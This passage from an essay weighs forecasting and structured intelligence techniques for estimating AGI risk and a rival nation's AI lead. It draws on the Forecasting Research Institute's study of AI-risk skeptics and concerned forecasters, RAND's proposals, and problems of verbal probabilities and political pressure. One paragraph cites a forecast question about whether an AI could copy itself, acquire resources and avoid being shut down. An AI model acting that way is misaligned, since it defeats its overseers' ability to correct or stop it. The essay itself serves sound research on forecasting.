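Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe a 25 percent chance would have had an average error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's error even after correction. Averaging pulls extreme guesses toward the middle, and it reduced the error of randomly generated numbers about as much as it reduced the analysts' error. But it also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, which it could not do for random numbers, so the analysts did know something that averaging helped reveal.

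An official who does not know whether to trust Analyst A or Analyst B could reasonably average their estimates of the threat from a rival AGI program, because the average can never be further from the truth than the worse estimate. But the average would hide the analysts' disagreement about whether a lead in AGI could be decisive. An agency could avoid this problem by printing the average beside the two estimates and the reasons for each.

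In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro of RAND argue that agencies should use carefully worded questions and explicit probabilities to support older techniques such as scenarios, not to replace them. They don't test this proposal, but it would produce forecasts that someone could later score.

### When people who disagree about AI work together

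The Forecasting Research Institute's study of eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics is more relevant to AGI than the studies involving tribes and graffiti, because its participants held strong and sincere beliefs about the technology. According to the institute's full report, the study ran in April and May 2023, after a 2022 tournament had revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters.

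As described earlier, the two groups hardly converged. Nearly all of the movement came from the worried group, and it is unclear whether the discussions caused it, because there was no control group that made the same forecasts twice without taking part in the discussions.

One of the best questions they found for changing their minds was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected an effect of only about one percentage point, but that is an average over the possible answers, and one answer could have a larger effect. If a "yes" had a 10 percent chance of happening and would narrow the gap by ten points, the expected effect would be one point.

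Even this question was hard to define. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong complained that one possible criterion, breaking into secure private computing clusters, seemed much harder to meet than the others. Two people who agreed in 2023 that the answer would change their views could still disagree in 2030 about what the answer was.

These results suggest that indicators may not settle the dispute over China. Learning who leads AI research in 2028 could change Analyst B's view a great deal, but only because both analysts had accepted convenient likelihoods in advance. Real skeptics and believers struggled to find any question whose answer would change their views as much. Their task was harder in one respect, because they were using events before 2030 to judge risks up to 2100, while events in 2028 should be better evidence about 2030.

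The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The skeptics gave a median 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come. Similarly, analysts who seem divided over whether China will gain a decisive advantage by 2030 might find that they agree about 2060, which would give them a reason to discuss speed rather than China.

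*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of such collaborations. The researchers had chosen people who disagreed sharply, so ordinary officials might change their views more. *Why They Disagree* (2025) instead sorted the arguments that prominent people had made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. In both studies, the two sides differed mainly in what they expected to happen and why, not in their moral values.

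### Which goal the evidence supports

There is modest evidence that the techniques make disagreement more visible. Artner and colleagues found that papers built around assumptions checks were especially clear about which statements were assumptions. Participants in the AI study learned to explain each other's views and found that time accounted for much of their disagreement. But RAND doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes without a clear conclusion. No one has shown that officials make better decisions when they see a disagreement laid out.

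The evidence that these techniques improve accuracy is weaker. Averaging and correcting estimates improved accuracy in a puzzle with a known answer, but analysis of competing hypotheses has mostly failed to help. Nobody has tested whether a key assumptions check or a conditional estimate makes forecasts about AGI more accurate.

In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Kristian Gustafson defends structured techniques mainly because they make reasoning transparent and open to review. Even if they improve accuracy only slightly, they leave a record that colleagues can later compare with events, and that feedback helps analysts improve. He also says the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic mistakes, which is plausible but much harder to demonstrate.

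Feedback on the threat estimate would come too late and reveal too little. Suppose Analyst A gives China a 9 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage by the end of 2030, and Analyst B gives it a 0.15 percent chance. If China does not gain one, someone who had thought A and B equally likely to be right should lower A's chance of having been right only from 50 to 48 percent. An agency that wants to know whose judgment to trust has to score the analysts on smaller questions that arise more often, such as Huawei's chip output or how far Chinese models lag at release.

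The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts of this kind from a panel of AI experts, unusually accurate forecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports one round, on whether AI will speed up its own development. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, covers AGI timelines and near-term results on METR's time-horizon measure. It also repeats a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, the panel's first repeated question. Researchers can use repeated questions to see who changes their mind, and within months they can check the short-term forecasts against METR's results. Someone who predicts time horizons well could still be wrong about whether a lead is decisive.

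### False precision and political pressure

Many analysts dislike giving numbers for something as uncertain as AGI. An analyst who writes "60 percent" may be unable to say why the figure isn't 70, and a reader may mistake it for a measurement. The British analysts' results give some support to this objection, since their numbers were worse than a flat guess.

Numbers can also mislead when it is unclear what question they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its panel what percentage of the panel would eventually describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. In an early report, it mistakenly presented the average answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. Someone who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of the panel will. Readers noticed the error, and the institute corrected both the report and its post,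 *Introducing LEAP*.

The best reply is that words have the same faults as numbers, but the faults are harder to see. In 1951 American intelligence officials called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. If the British analysts had called each tribe "possible" or "likely", nobody would have noticed that their probabilities added up to more than 150 percent. An analyst who can't tell 60 percent from 70 may still be able to tell 60 from 5, and the estimates of Analysts A and B differ by that much. When analysts are less certain, the agency can print a range.

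Political pressure is harder to counter. An official who wants export controls can raise the probability of AGI in the conditional estimate from 30 to 35 percent, just past the threshold for action, and no analyst could prove the change wrong. Artner and colleagues note that some readers of intelligence may want support for their side in policy disputes at least as much as they want good analysis.

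Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove that pressure. Both 30 and 35 percent count as "unlikely" under Directive 203, so an official could claim that the same sentence supported acting or waiting. If an analyst changes a number, colleagues who can still see the old one can ask what new evidence justified the change. Agencies could have analysts record their estimates separately before any senior official reads a draft, and keep those records. A director who disagreed could then add a dissent but could not quietly alter the figure. This would offer little protection to analysts who expect to be fired for their estimates. The British experiment can't show how those analysts would behave, because none of its participants had a boss who wanted a particular answer.
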